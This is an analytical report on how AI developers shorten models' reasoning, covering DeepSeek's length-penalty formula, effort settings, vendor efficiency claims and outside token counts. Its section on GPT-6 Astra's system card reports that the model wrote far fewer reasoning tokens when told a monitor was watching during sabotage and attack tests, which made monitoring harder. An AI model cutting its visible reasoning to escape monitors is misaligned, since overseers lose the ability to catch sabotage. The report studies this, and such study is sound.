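DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro is more token-efficient than V3.2 on reasoning tasks such as Humanity's Last Exam. But its account of V4's post-training doesn't give the length penalty's formula or coefficients, or the context windows used in RL, and it doesn't compare V4 with an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty. V4 also has a new architecture, new training data and distillation in place of V3.2's final RL stage, so it's unknown how much of the improvement came from the length penalty.

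DeepSeek's other documents add little. DeepSeek (2026) writes in its formal documentation for V4 that the model "aims to balance reasoning capabilities with output length", but doesn't explain how. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for coding, and respondents reported "occasional over-thinking" among its faults.

### The length penalty in V4.1-Flash

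DeepSeek published a formula five months later, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a smaller successor. During RL, the system prompt contains an effort level *b* between 1 and 100. The model writes several responses to each problem at each of a few effort levels, and DeepSeek adds this term to the reward of each response:

*r* = −min{*C*max, *k*(*b*) × ℓ / *L*norm}

In this formula, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, *L*norm is a fixed reference length, and *C*max is the largest deduction allowed. The coefficient *k*(*b*) sets the price of a token, which falls as the effort level rises:

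*k*(*b*) = *k*₀ × exp(−(*b* − *b*min) / τ)

The constant *k*₀ is the price at the lowest training level, *b*min, and τ controls how quickly the price falls. DeepSeek does not give the values of the constants. With invented ones (*k*₀ = 0.4, *L*norm = 10,000, *b*min = 25, τ = 25 and *C*max = 0.5), two correct responses that each earn 1 before the deduction would score as follows:

| Effort level | Price *k*(*b*) | Reward for 4,000 tokens | Reward for 12,000 tokens | Difference |
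|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 75 | 0.054 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training strongly favors the short response at effort 25 but barely favors it at effort 100. Each response is compared only with others at the same effort level, so a low-effort response isn't penalized for being less accurate than a higher-effort one that used far more tokens.

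Because the deduction is capped, the penalty gives the model no reason to shorten a response that would still be over the cap. With the invented values, a response at effort 25 reaches the cap at 12,500 tokens, and a response of 80,000 tokens loses the same amount. But the cap also ensures that every correct response in this example scores higher than every wrong one, since a correct response scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most zero.

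Unlike Toggle, Moonshot's method of alternating token budgets, this formula has no exception for problems the model rarely solves. If every attempt at a problem fails, the shorter failures score above the group's average, and training makes them more likely. The small penalty per token at high effort levels limits this problem.

DeepSeek also explains why it chose an exponential. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem rises with the length of its reasoning, but that each extra token helps less than the one before. The best place to stop is where the gain from one more token equals its price. If the gain shrinks exponentially, as *a* × exp(−ℓ/*s*), an exponential price makes the best length increase in a straight line with the effort level:

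ℓ* = constant + (*s*/τ) × (*b* − *b*min)

If *s* is 5,000 tokens and τ is 25, each increase of 25 in the effort level adds 5,000 tokens to the preferred length. If there is no penalty on tokens, the gain from another token is always above zero, so the model should never stop. This agrees with the theorem by Zhai and colleagues that no finite stopping time is optimal when the reward depends only on the outcome. DeepSeek calls its derivation a local approximation and does not expect measured lengths to follow the line exactly.

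This derivation matters for interpretability because it gives a reason for the design as well as the design. The reason involves only the chance of success and the number of tokens, and a developer can estimate both by sampling responses.

### What the effort setting saves

Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. The benefit varied between benchmarks. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, even though responses on every benchmark at least doubled in length. Using effort 25 instead of 100 therefore saves at least half the tokens on GPQA with little loss of accuracy, but on Apex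 it loses more than half of the correct answers.

DeepSeek found that effort levels between 60 and 80 achieve most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half the tokens. DeepSeek's public service offers levels 50, 75 and 100, named low, high and max.

The effort setting is less predictable for agents. In the main text, DeepSeek describes accuracy on software engineering tasks as rising steadily with effort. In the appendix, it tests three agent frameworks on two coding benchmarks. More effort always uses more tokens in these tests, but in most cases accuracy plateaus or dips at intermediate levels. A user who raises effort by one level may therefore pay for more tokens and get a slightly worse result.

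These tests compare different settings of one trained model and don't include a model trained without the penalty, so, as with V4, they can't show how many tokens the penalty saves at equal accuracy. DeepSeek credits "essentially all" of the gains from its post-training to better and more varied training data, and describes the training algorithms as standard. It says it also improved token efficiency by averaging the weights of models from separate RL runs and starting the next run from the result. Moonshot had averaged weights for a similar purpose in k1.5.

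### How length can change by accident

Training systems can unintentionally make a model's responses shorter. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt a rollout at any time to make room for other work. If the system restarted interrupted rollouts from the beginning, short responses would be more likely to finish. With a 5% chance of interruption per thousand tokens, for example, a 2,000-token response would finish uninterrupted about 90% of the time, and a 20,000-token response only about 36%. The model would then learn from too many short responses. For V4, DeepSeek avoided this by saving each token as the model writes it and resuming interrupted rollouts where they stopped.

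V4.1-Flash had a related problem. Its training starts on finished rollouts while others are still running, so short rollouts, which finish first, dominate the early training data. DeepSeek can discard some of these early rollouts to keep the model from adapting to "overly short sequences".

A fall in token use between two models is therefore weak evidence of any particular method, especially a sophisticated one. For example, in October 2026 DeepSeek advertised V4.1-Flash-1017 as having "shorter outputs than the previous version" and better results, but the text of the announcement gives no token counts and does not explain the reduction (DeepSeek, 2026). According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, the update changed only the weights, not the architecture or prompt format, so the shorter outputs must come from further training. DeepSeek describes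 that training only as RL "with self-feedback".

Outside researchers can also mistake one model for another. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports repeating 20 earlier V4-Flash prompts through DeepSeek's service with the same settings and getting chains of thought four to five times shorter on every problem. The paper concludes that DeepSeek had changed the model behind the name. DeepSeek (2026) announced when it launched V4.1-Flash that it would redirect V4-Flash requests to the new model, which probably explains the change. The comparison covers only length, so it doesn't measure token efficiency. The requests also specified "medium" effort, which is not one of the three levels DeepSeek offers for V4.1-Flash.

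### How Qwen3 switches reasoning off and limits it

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in spring 2025, was an early model that could answer with or without a chain of thought. Alibaba first taught the model to reason at length, through fine-tuning and RL. It then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, a step that the Qwen3 technical report of May 2025 calls "thinking mode fusion". A short command in the prompt indicated whether to reason. Examples without reasoning had an empty reasoning section, so the model learned to fill the section or leave it empty depending on the command.

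Fusion also made possible a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of reasoning tokens set by the user. When the chain of thought reaches that number, the software stops it, inserts a sentence to the effect that time is limited and the model must now answer, and closes the reasoning section. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. Alibaba did not train the model to answer from incomplete reasoning, and reported that the ability emerged from learning both modes.

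Moonshot's token budgets change what a model learns, whereas Qwen3's budget applies only during use and doesn't teach the model to reach an answer sooner. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a chain of thought that would have taken 5,000 is unaffected, and one that would have taken 12,000 loses its last third. Zhai and colleagues used almost the same procedure to measure redundancy, and their results suggest that many chains could lose their last third without harm. But a fixed budget also cuts long chains that need every token.

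### What Alibaba discloses about later Qwen models

According to Alibaba's model card, Qwen3.5 reasons by default and no longer officially supports controlling reasoning with a command in the prompt, so developers must switch it off through an API setting. Alibaba advises a context window of at least 128,000 tokens "to preserve thinking capabilities", which suggests that long chains of thought remained normal.

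Where the card mentions efficiency, it means cheaper tokens or faster training. Its "Efficient Hybrid Architecture" speeds up the generation of each token. The card describes RL on a very large scale but mentions no length penalty or token budget, and its benchmark tables include no token counts. For more detail, it refers readers to a blog post instead of a technical report. Compared with the Qwen3 report, the card contains very little about how training affects reasoning length.

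Qwen 3.7 Max has at least one effort level that is set in the prompt. *Trace as State* (2026) reports that Alibaba's evaluation guidance recommended a paragraph that sets the effort to "xhigh" and asks the model to check its assumptions and consider alternatives. The "xhigh" setting appears only in that paragraph and is not a value in the programming interface. DeepSeek uses a similar instruction for Think Max and has explained that it also trained that mode with its own length penalty. The text of Alibaba's instruction does not show whether Qwen 3.7 Max received any special training for this effort level.

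### Where the reports look inside the models

The V4 report contains one diagnosis based on the model's internals, which links sudden jumps in the training error to extreme values, or outliers. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The outliers occurred in these layers, and the router appeared to make them worse.

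DeepSeek's clamping keeps one part of each expert's calculation between −10 and 10 and caps another at 10. A second remedy, called Anticipatory Routing, chooses the experts with a slightly older copy of the model's weights, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer change in step. It slows training by about 20% while active, so DeepSeek turns it on only after a jump and turns it off later. DeepSeek cannot fully explain why either remedy works and plans to monitor the model's internal measurements more closely.

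DeepSeek published an observation about its model's internals, along with fixes it couldn't explain, so it is somewhat less likely to have left out a similar observation about reasoning length. This inference is weak, however, because DeepSeek left out the formula for V4's length penalty, which it certainly had.

The reports contain other words that a search for interpretability would find:

| Document | Passages covered | Closest matches |
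|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Conclusion | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Introduction, part of the architecture, pre-training, post-training, evaluation and conclusion | "Outliers" are extreme values that disturb training. "Hidden states" are activations saved to reduce storage. "Probes" is a verb in a description of a mathematics test |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Introduction, part of the architecture, post-training, evaluation, conclusion and appendices | "Representation distributions" describes differences between image and text tokens, which DeepSeek takes into account when balancing work among experts. "Attribution" is a skill that some test documents require |
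| Qwen3.5 model card | Everything up to the closing advice on settings | "Activated" parameters and experts are those in use for a given token |

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba credits interpretability with shortening reasoning in these passages. This absence is most informative for V4.1-Flash, because DeepSeek gives both the formula and the argument for it, and neither uses anything from inside the model. For V4, the finding covers DeepSeek's account of post-training, which describes the length penalties but is too brief to show how DeepSeek arrived at them. The Qwen3.5 card contains almost nothing about training methods, so Alibaba probably wouldn't have mentioned interpretability there even if it had used it. Alibaba has published interpretability work on its models separately, under the name Qwen-Scope.

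## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say about using fewer tokens

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose roughly as little as Alibaba now does about how training affects the length of reasoning. They make most of their claims about token use in product announcements that compare a new model with an older one. These announcements seldom give token counts, and many of their efficiency figures are about price or speed. System cards, where developers report a model's safety tests, contain a few more details.

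### The claims and their baselines

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym. This test measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra succeeded in 42.4% of cases "while using substantially fewer output tokens" than Sol, which succeeded in 30.3%. On an internal test with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, and OpenAI writes that Astra used "far fewer" tokens. OpenAI doesn't give token counts for either test.

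A higher success rate lowers the number of tokens used per success even if the model's reasoning is no shorter. If both models had used the same number of tokens per attempt on ExploitGym, Astra would have needed 29% fewer tokens per success, because 30.3/42.4 is about 0.71.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* begins by claiming that both give better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens".

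Anthropic described Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as "more token-efficient than past Claude models". As evidence, it said Fable 5 had the highest score of any frontier model on FrontierCode, a set of difficult programming tasks, even at medium effort. That score doesn't show how many tokens Fable 5 used, because one model at medium effort can write more tokens than another at high effort.

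Google said that Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from mid-2026, used about 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and was better at coding and knowledge work, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*. Google had reported a saving of about 45% from switching Gemini 3.5 Flash's thinking level from Medium to Low, according to The Technology Express' *Google Adds Efficient Gemini 3.5 Flash Mode*.

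The table also includes a claim about Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. The claim comes from a review by Every, a technology publication.

| Model | Compared with | Claimed saving | Claimed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym | "Substantially fewer" output tokens | 42.4% against 30.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Earlier models | "Fewer output tokens" | Better results on demanding tasks |
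| Claude Fable 5 | Past Claude models | "More token-efficient" | Top score on FrontierCode, even at medium effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 at low and medium effort | Fable 5 | Substantially lower cost | At least as good |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash at Low | The same model at Medium | About 45% fewer tokens | Better than Gemini 3 Flash on software engineering |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | About 17% fewer output tokens | Better coding and knowledge work |

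Google's 45% claim has two baselines. The token saving is relative to Gemini 3.5 Flash at Medium, but the performance comparison is with Gemini 3 Flash, an older model. That comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by switching from Medium to Low.

The 17% claim compares both tokens and performance with the same predecessor, so it is closer to a claim of token efficiency. But the saving may come from taking fewer steps rather than from reasoning less at each one. Google attributes it to Gemini 3.6 Flash taking fewer reasoning steps and making fewer tool calls in long workflows, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*. An agent that used to finish a job in 12 steps of 1,000 tokens each and now finishes it in 10 would output 17% fewer tokens while reasoning for just as long at each step.

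Some of the other figures come from customers. In the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the chief executive of Higgsfield AI says the model uses "up to 20% fewer tokens than other models we've tested". The quotation doesn't name the other models, and "up to" means 20% was the best case.

### One claim at three effort levels

OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra uses fewer output tokens can be true at one effort level and false at another. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked OpenAI's models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and published the cost of each drawing. The request is very short, so nearly all of the charge is for output. Dividing the charge by the price per output token ($50 per million for GPT-6 Astra and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra) therefore gives an approximate token count:

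| Effort level | GPT-6 Astra: cost (tokens) | GPT-6.2 Astra: cost (tokens) | Change in cost | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ (3,700) | 11.55¢ (2,900) | −37% | −21% |
| Xhigh | 33.85¢ (6,800) | 17.70¢ (4,400) | −48% | −35% |
| Max | 63.21¢ (12,600) | 88.71¢ (22,200) | +40% | +75% |

On this task, the newer model used fewer tokens at high and xhigh effort but many more at max. The cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, used about 34% fewer tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort, 25% more at xhigh and roughly the same number at max.

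Each count comes from a single drawing, and a second attempt could have a different length. The counts include the drawing's code as well as the reasoning, and the drawings differ in quality. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing at max effort was the most detailed, so some of the extra tokens may have gone into that detail. Even so, the change ranged from −35% to +75% across effort levels for the same two models and the same request, so a claim of "fewer tokens" is incomplete unless it states the effort level.

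OpenAI's benchmark tables make it hard to tell which effort level was used. According to a note in the GPT-6 Astra announcement, each score is the model's highest at any effort level, so it may come from a setting that uses far more tokens than the one most customers choose.

### Lower prices and faster output

OpenAI reports much of GPT-6.2's improvement as lower cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had also lowered its prices, by 20% for ordinary input and output and by 60% for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. An agent rereads the record of its earlier work at every step, so cached input can make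 up much of its bill.

The next table separates the two effects for an agent's task with invented token counts. The prices are OpenAI's, per million tokens.

| Type of token | Number | GPT-6 Astra price | Cost | GPT-6.2 Astra price | Cost with the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $10 | $1.00 | $8 | $0.80 |
| Cached input | 1,000,000 | $1 | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Output | 20,000 | $50 | $1.00 | $40 | $0.80 |
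| Total | | | $3.00 | | $2.00 |

In this example, the price cut alone reduces the bill by a third. To bring it down to $1.00, a third of the original, the new model would also have to use half as many tokens of every type. The reduction needed depends on the mix of token types. If the whole bill were for output, reaching a third of the original cost would take 58% fewer tokens, but if it were all for cached input, 17% fewer would be enough.

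OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, at 5% of the cost. The two models have the same prices for new input and output, and Fable's cached input is cheaper, so at list prices the twentyfold difference in cost must come from the number of tokens. A mismatch in effort levels could explain much of it, since moving GPT-6.2 Astra from xhigh to max multiplied the cost of Willison's drawing by five. If the settings were comparable, the gap in token efficiency would be very large. OpenAI also notes that Fable's results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model.

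Of OpenAI's two new models, GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Most of the saving comes from Sol's prices, which are all a quarter of Astra's. At those prices, Sol needed only about 20% fewer tokens than Astra to reach a fifth of the cost (0.20/0.25 = 0.8).

A higher price per token can also hide a drop in token use. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at roughly double the price of GPT-5.4, but an independent analysis found that the effective cost was only about 20% higher, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI's next model is aimed squarely at autonomous work*. If use of every type of token fell by the same proportion, GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 (1.2/2 = 0.6).

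GPT-6 Astra also cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, OpenAI says Astra uses roughly 70% fewer tokens than Sol on equivalent tasks. Even a saving that large would lower the bill by only 25% (0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75). The 70% figure needs confirmation, because OpenAI's launch announcement describes the saving without giving a number. APIYI also lists the xhigh effort level as new with Astra, but OpenAI's system card mentions running Sol at an effort "between high and x-high".

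Anthropic also kept Fable 5's base prices for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed, by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If cached input made up a third of a customer's bill, this would save 25% without reducing the number of tokens. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.1 matches Fable 5 at substantially lower cost, and part of that saving may come from the price cut.

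Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises 20% lower input and output prices for Fable 5.2 and up to 30% faster output. An optional fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. Faster output shortens the user's wait, but the model may still generate just as many tokens.

OpenAI's time savings also have mixed causes. OpenAI simulated how long its models would take on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Fewer tokens, faster generation and fewer actions on the screen would all reduce the time. OpenAI also advertises that Astra completes tasks 1.9 times as fast on another test, Mind2Web, but that figure includes the effect of an update to the software around the model.

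### Controls over the length of reasoning

All three companies let customers choose how much a model reasons. Google introduced a "thinking budget" with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. In the full headline of *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash introduces 'thinking budgets' that cut AI costs*, OODA Loop puts the saving at 600%, but a cost can't fall by more than 100%. If OODA Loop means that full reasoning costs 600% more than the lowest setting, using the lowest setting saves about 86%.

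Effort levels are now the more common control. Claude Opus 5 can be set to low, medium or high effort, which Anthropic presents as a way to balance cost against capability, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). Fable 5 has five levels, from low to max, and APIYI lists the same five for GPT-6 Astra.

Some models also adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Fable 5 varies the depth and duration of its reasoning with each prompt, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this feature as always on. The effort level thus sets Fable 5's general tendency to reason, while the actual amount depends on the question. Fable 5 also supports "task budgets" as a beta feature, according to the third-party guide ClaudeKit.

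A saving from these controls, like one from Kimi K3's effort levels, is not in itself a gain in token efficiency. Google's 45% saving, for example, compares two settings of one model. Anthropic's claim about Fable 5.1 comes closer to describing an efficiency gain, because it compares a new model with an old one at equal or better performance, but it measures cost instead of tokens.

Comparing two models at the same effort level doesn't show which uses tokens more efficiently, because the labels have no fixed meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought at medium effort are substantially shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could produce such a difference by training the new model to treat "medium" as a lower level of effort. Users would then see fewer tokens, and perhaps lower accuracy on hard problems, until they raised the setting.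 A fair comparison would plot accuracy against tokens for both models across all their effort levels.

Developers can also reduce average token use by changing the default effort setting. Google made Low the recommended default for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity, its platform for developers. According to Every, Anthropic sets Fable 5.1 to high effort by default in the programming tool Claude Code and to medium in the Claude.ai chat service.

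Instructions in the prompt can also shorten a model's output without further training. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, it told the model to avoid "excessive test files" and unnecessary complexity, much as it does in its own coding product. OpenAI did not optimize the wording for the test.

More effort doesn't always help Anthropic's models either. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, Fable 5 performed best at high effort rather than max, according to a correction in the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

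The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, gives most scores at each model's highest available effort. On FrontierCode 2.0, however, it compares Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort (49.1%) with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium (41.1%). The page gives no token counts for these runs, so readers can't tell from the scores which model used tokens more efficiently.

### What the companies say caused the savings

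The table sorts the claims above into four grades by how fully the developer explains the shorter reasoning, from a full description of the method to no explanation. It includes Moonshot and DeepSeek for comparison.

| Grade | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Moonshot and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Method described | None | Moonshot's Toggle; DeepSeek's length penalty for V4.1-Flash |
| Method named only | None | DeepSeek's "chain-of-thought compression training" for V3.1 |
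| General credit to training or RL | GPT-6 Astra | None |
| No cause given | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Claude Fable 5 and 5.1; Gemini 3.6 Flash | DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 |

The only general statement crediting training for lower token use is in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a second OpenAI post about the model, written for business customers. It describes Astra as "trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries". This wording indicates that OpenAI deliberately trained for lower token use and did not get it only as a by-product of a better model. It doesn't identify the method, which could be a length penalty, a token budget, distillation from a model that reasons briefly, a selection of short examples, or a reward based on probes.

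OpenAI makes two other statements about training, but neither explains how Astra reasons with fewer tokens. In the launch announcement, OpenAI credits Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but this refers to the model as a whole. It also writes that it trained Astra to include only relevant context in its work instead of repeating unnecessary information. This would shorten the documents Astra produces, but OpenAI doesn't connect it with the chain of thought.

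The system card's training section is no more specific. OpenAI writes that RL teaches its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. Trying more strategies and checking for mistakes would, if anything, make reasoning longer.

Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash uses fewer reasoning steps and tool calls, but doesn't explain how it achieved this. Almost any training method that made an agent more token-efficient could have the same effect. Google also says that it built the model on feedback from customers and developers, which may explain why it wanted to save tokens.

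In 2025, Tulsee Doshi of Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a problem with overthinking its responses and said the company planned to improve its "dynamic thinking", according to Briefly's *Google announces faster, more efficient Gemini AI model*. Overthinking is noticeable in the model's output, so the remark doesn't imply that Google examined the model's activations. The same year, Jack Rae of Google spoke at the AI Engineer World's Fair about the research behind thinking in Gemini. AI Engineer summarizes the approach as identifying the resource that limits intelligence and then changing the system to overcome that limit, which Rae illustrated with the history of language models since the 1940s. This principle helps explain why developers added reasoning, but it doesn't identify a way to shorten it.

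The people OpenAI quotes on Astra's token use are customers. The chief executive of Datacurve, for example, says the model took fewer steps and achieved record token efficiency on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Customers can measure the tokens they are billed for, but they can't see how OpenAI trained the model.

### How GPT-6 Astra reasons with fewer words

The GPT-6 Astra system card contains the most detailed evidence on shorter reasoning from any of the three companies. OpenAI collected it to find out whether a second model, acting as a monitor, could detect misconduct by reading Astra's chain of thought. Astra often writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves the chain of thought empty or nearly so. In a test where OpenAI instructed the models to secretly sabotage its software, Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matched budget above zero.

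OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitoring to shorter and less informative chains of thought, and to a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Propensity and necessity are different causes. Training with a length penalty could make a model less likely to write out its steps, even when they would help. A more capable network can do more of the reasoning internally, so it no longer needs to write those steps.

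The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found evidence that Astra needs fewer written steps. It had models answer mathematics competition problems without a chain of thought, then estimated each model's time horizon, the length of the problems it solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's result may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. If most of the difference is real, part of Astra's token savings probably comes from a stronger network, and a length penalty could have trained the model to use that strength.

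AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of its reasoning is still understandable, but it more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. A model that compresses its reasoning can save tokens without skipping steps, because it can write each step in fewer words.

A change in the network's design is another possible cause. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means passing information through the same layers several times before writing a token. The system card's detailed monitoring results do not mention the technique, so the report needs confirmation. If it is correct, Astra does some of its reasoning as extra computation on each token. It could then write fewer tokens without a proportional drop in computation, and part of the saving customers see from fewer tokens would be offset by a higher cost per token.

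A model can also write less for reasons unrelated to efficiency. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. In those runs, Astra wrote substantially fewer reasoning tokens, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. Some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained no chain of thought, so they would look exceptionally efficient if judged by token count.

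Shorter reasoning gives monitors less to read, and OpenAI's tests found that monitoring generally improves as the chain of thought gets longer. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length from Astra and Sol, the gap in how easily the two models could be monitored largely closed in three test environments, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two others. Some of the text that a length penalty would discourage is therefore useful for safety, even if the model can reach the right answer without it.

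### Whether the documents credit interpretability

None of the passages in the next table credits interpretability with reducing token use. The third column lists the phrases that come closest to interpretability terms.

| Document | Passages covered | Closest matches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra | Main text, benchmark tables and most footnotes | "Interpretation" refers to unclear instructions from users |
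| OpenAI, post on Astra for businesses | Whole text | None |
| OpenAI, system card for Astra | Overview, training, internal deployment, model safety and monitoring results; parts of the sections on robustness and dangerous capabilities | "Probes" identify refusals in safety tests. "Activation monitoring" is a possible addition to reading the chain of thought |
| OpenAI, announcement of GPT-6.2 | Opening | None |
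| Anthropic, announcement of Fable 5 | Software engineering | None |
| Anthropic, announcement of Fable 5.2 | Introduction | None |
| Anthropic, product page for Fable 5.2 | Whole text | None |
| Constellation Research and The Next Web, on Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's efficiency claims | None |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate summary of the system card's main findings, does not explain the shorter reasoning either.

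Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its test scores. In the system card, OpenAI uses probes to find those refusals and counts them as correct answers, to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. These probes are unrelated to the length of reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't say in that passage whether they read activations.

The mention of activation monitoring is more relevant, because shorter reasoning has given OpenAI a new reason to use interpretability, which is the opposite direction from spillover. Astra's chain of thought has become less informative, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. It lists monitoring activations as one option.

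## Outside measurements of how many tokens the models use

Independent testers publish some of the token counts that developers leave out. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gives each model a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and reports the model's combined score and the number of output tokens it used. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at maximum effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000.

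Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 scored higher on long office projects and scientific programming, while Astra did better on command-line work and business workflows. Still, a nearly threefold difference in token use at the same overall score is much better evidence of token efficiency than anything in the launch announcements.

Artificial Analysis's results also support OpenAI's claim that Astra needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of coding tests, Astra at maximum effort used a third of Sol's tokens per task and scored 62 to Sol's 55. The two-thirds reduction in tokens is close to the 70% saving that APIYI attributed to OpenAI.

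The costs suggest a smaller reduction in tokens. Astra's prices are 2.5 times Sol's for every type of token, so if Astra had used a third as many tokens of each type, its cost per task would have been 17% lower than Sol's. On the coding tests, it was about 15% higher. When tokens are weighted by price, Astra used about 54% less than Sol on those tests (1.15/2.5 = 0.46). On the Intelligence Index, where Astra's cost per task was about 60% higher, the same calculation gives a reduction of 36%.

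### Counts from August to November 2026

The table lists the available token counts for recent models, all at maximum effort. Two Artificial Analysis pages give the later figures for Astra (*GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*) and the figures for Anthropic's newest model (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The technology site i-SCOOP reported Artificial Analysis' figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in August.

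| Model | Version of the index | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August | 53 | 130 million in total |
| GPT-6 Astra | September (4.3) | 53 | 27,000 per task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September (4.3) | 53 | 78,000 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn (5) | 57 | 54.3 million in total |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn (5) | 65 | 275 million in total |

Rows are comparable only if they use the same version of the index, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones. V4-Pro scored 53 in August but 36 on the September version, on which Astra scored 53.

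On version 5, Fable 5.2 scored 8 points higher than Astra but used five times as many tokens. A customer could reasonably choose either model, so these two rows don't show which is more token-efficient. The September rows allow that comparison because the scores are equal.

### How outsiders count reasoning they cannot read

Testers can't count the tokens in a chain of thought that the developer hides, so Artificial Analysis uses the token counts that each developer's API reports, which developers also use to bill customers. In the rare cases where a provider reports no count, Artificial Analysis counts the tokens in the text with a standard tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens.

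Some services show a summary in place of the raw reasoning, and counting the summary's tokens would give a figure that is far too low. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens and the user sees a 500-token summary, the visible text would give one-twentieth of the true count. The token count that the developer reports avoids this error, but outsiders have to trust it.

Response times offer a rough check on how many tokens a model uses. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort takes about 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, then generates 103 tokens per second. If it reasons at the same speed, it writes roughly 24,000 tokens before answering. The true number would be lower if there is any wait before the reasoning begins. When a model's weights are available for anyone to download, testers can run it themselves and count every token.

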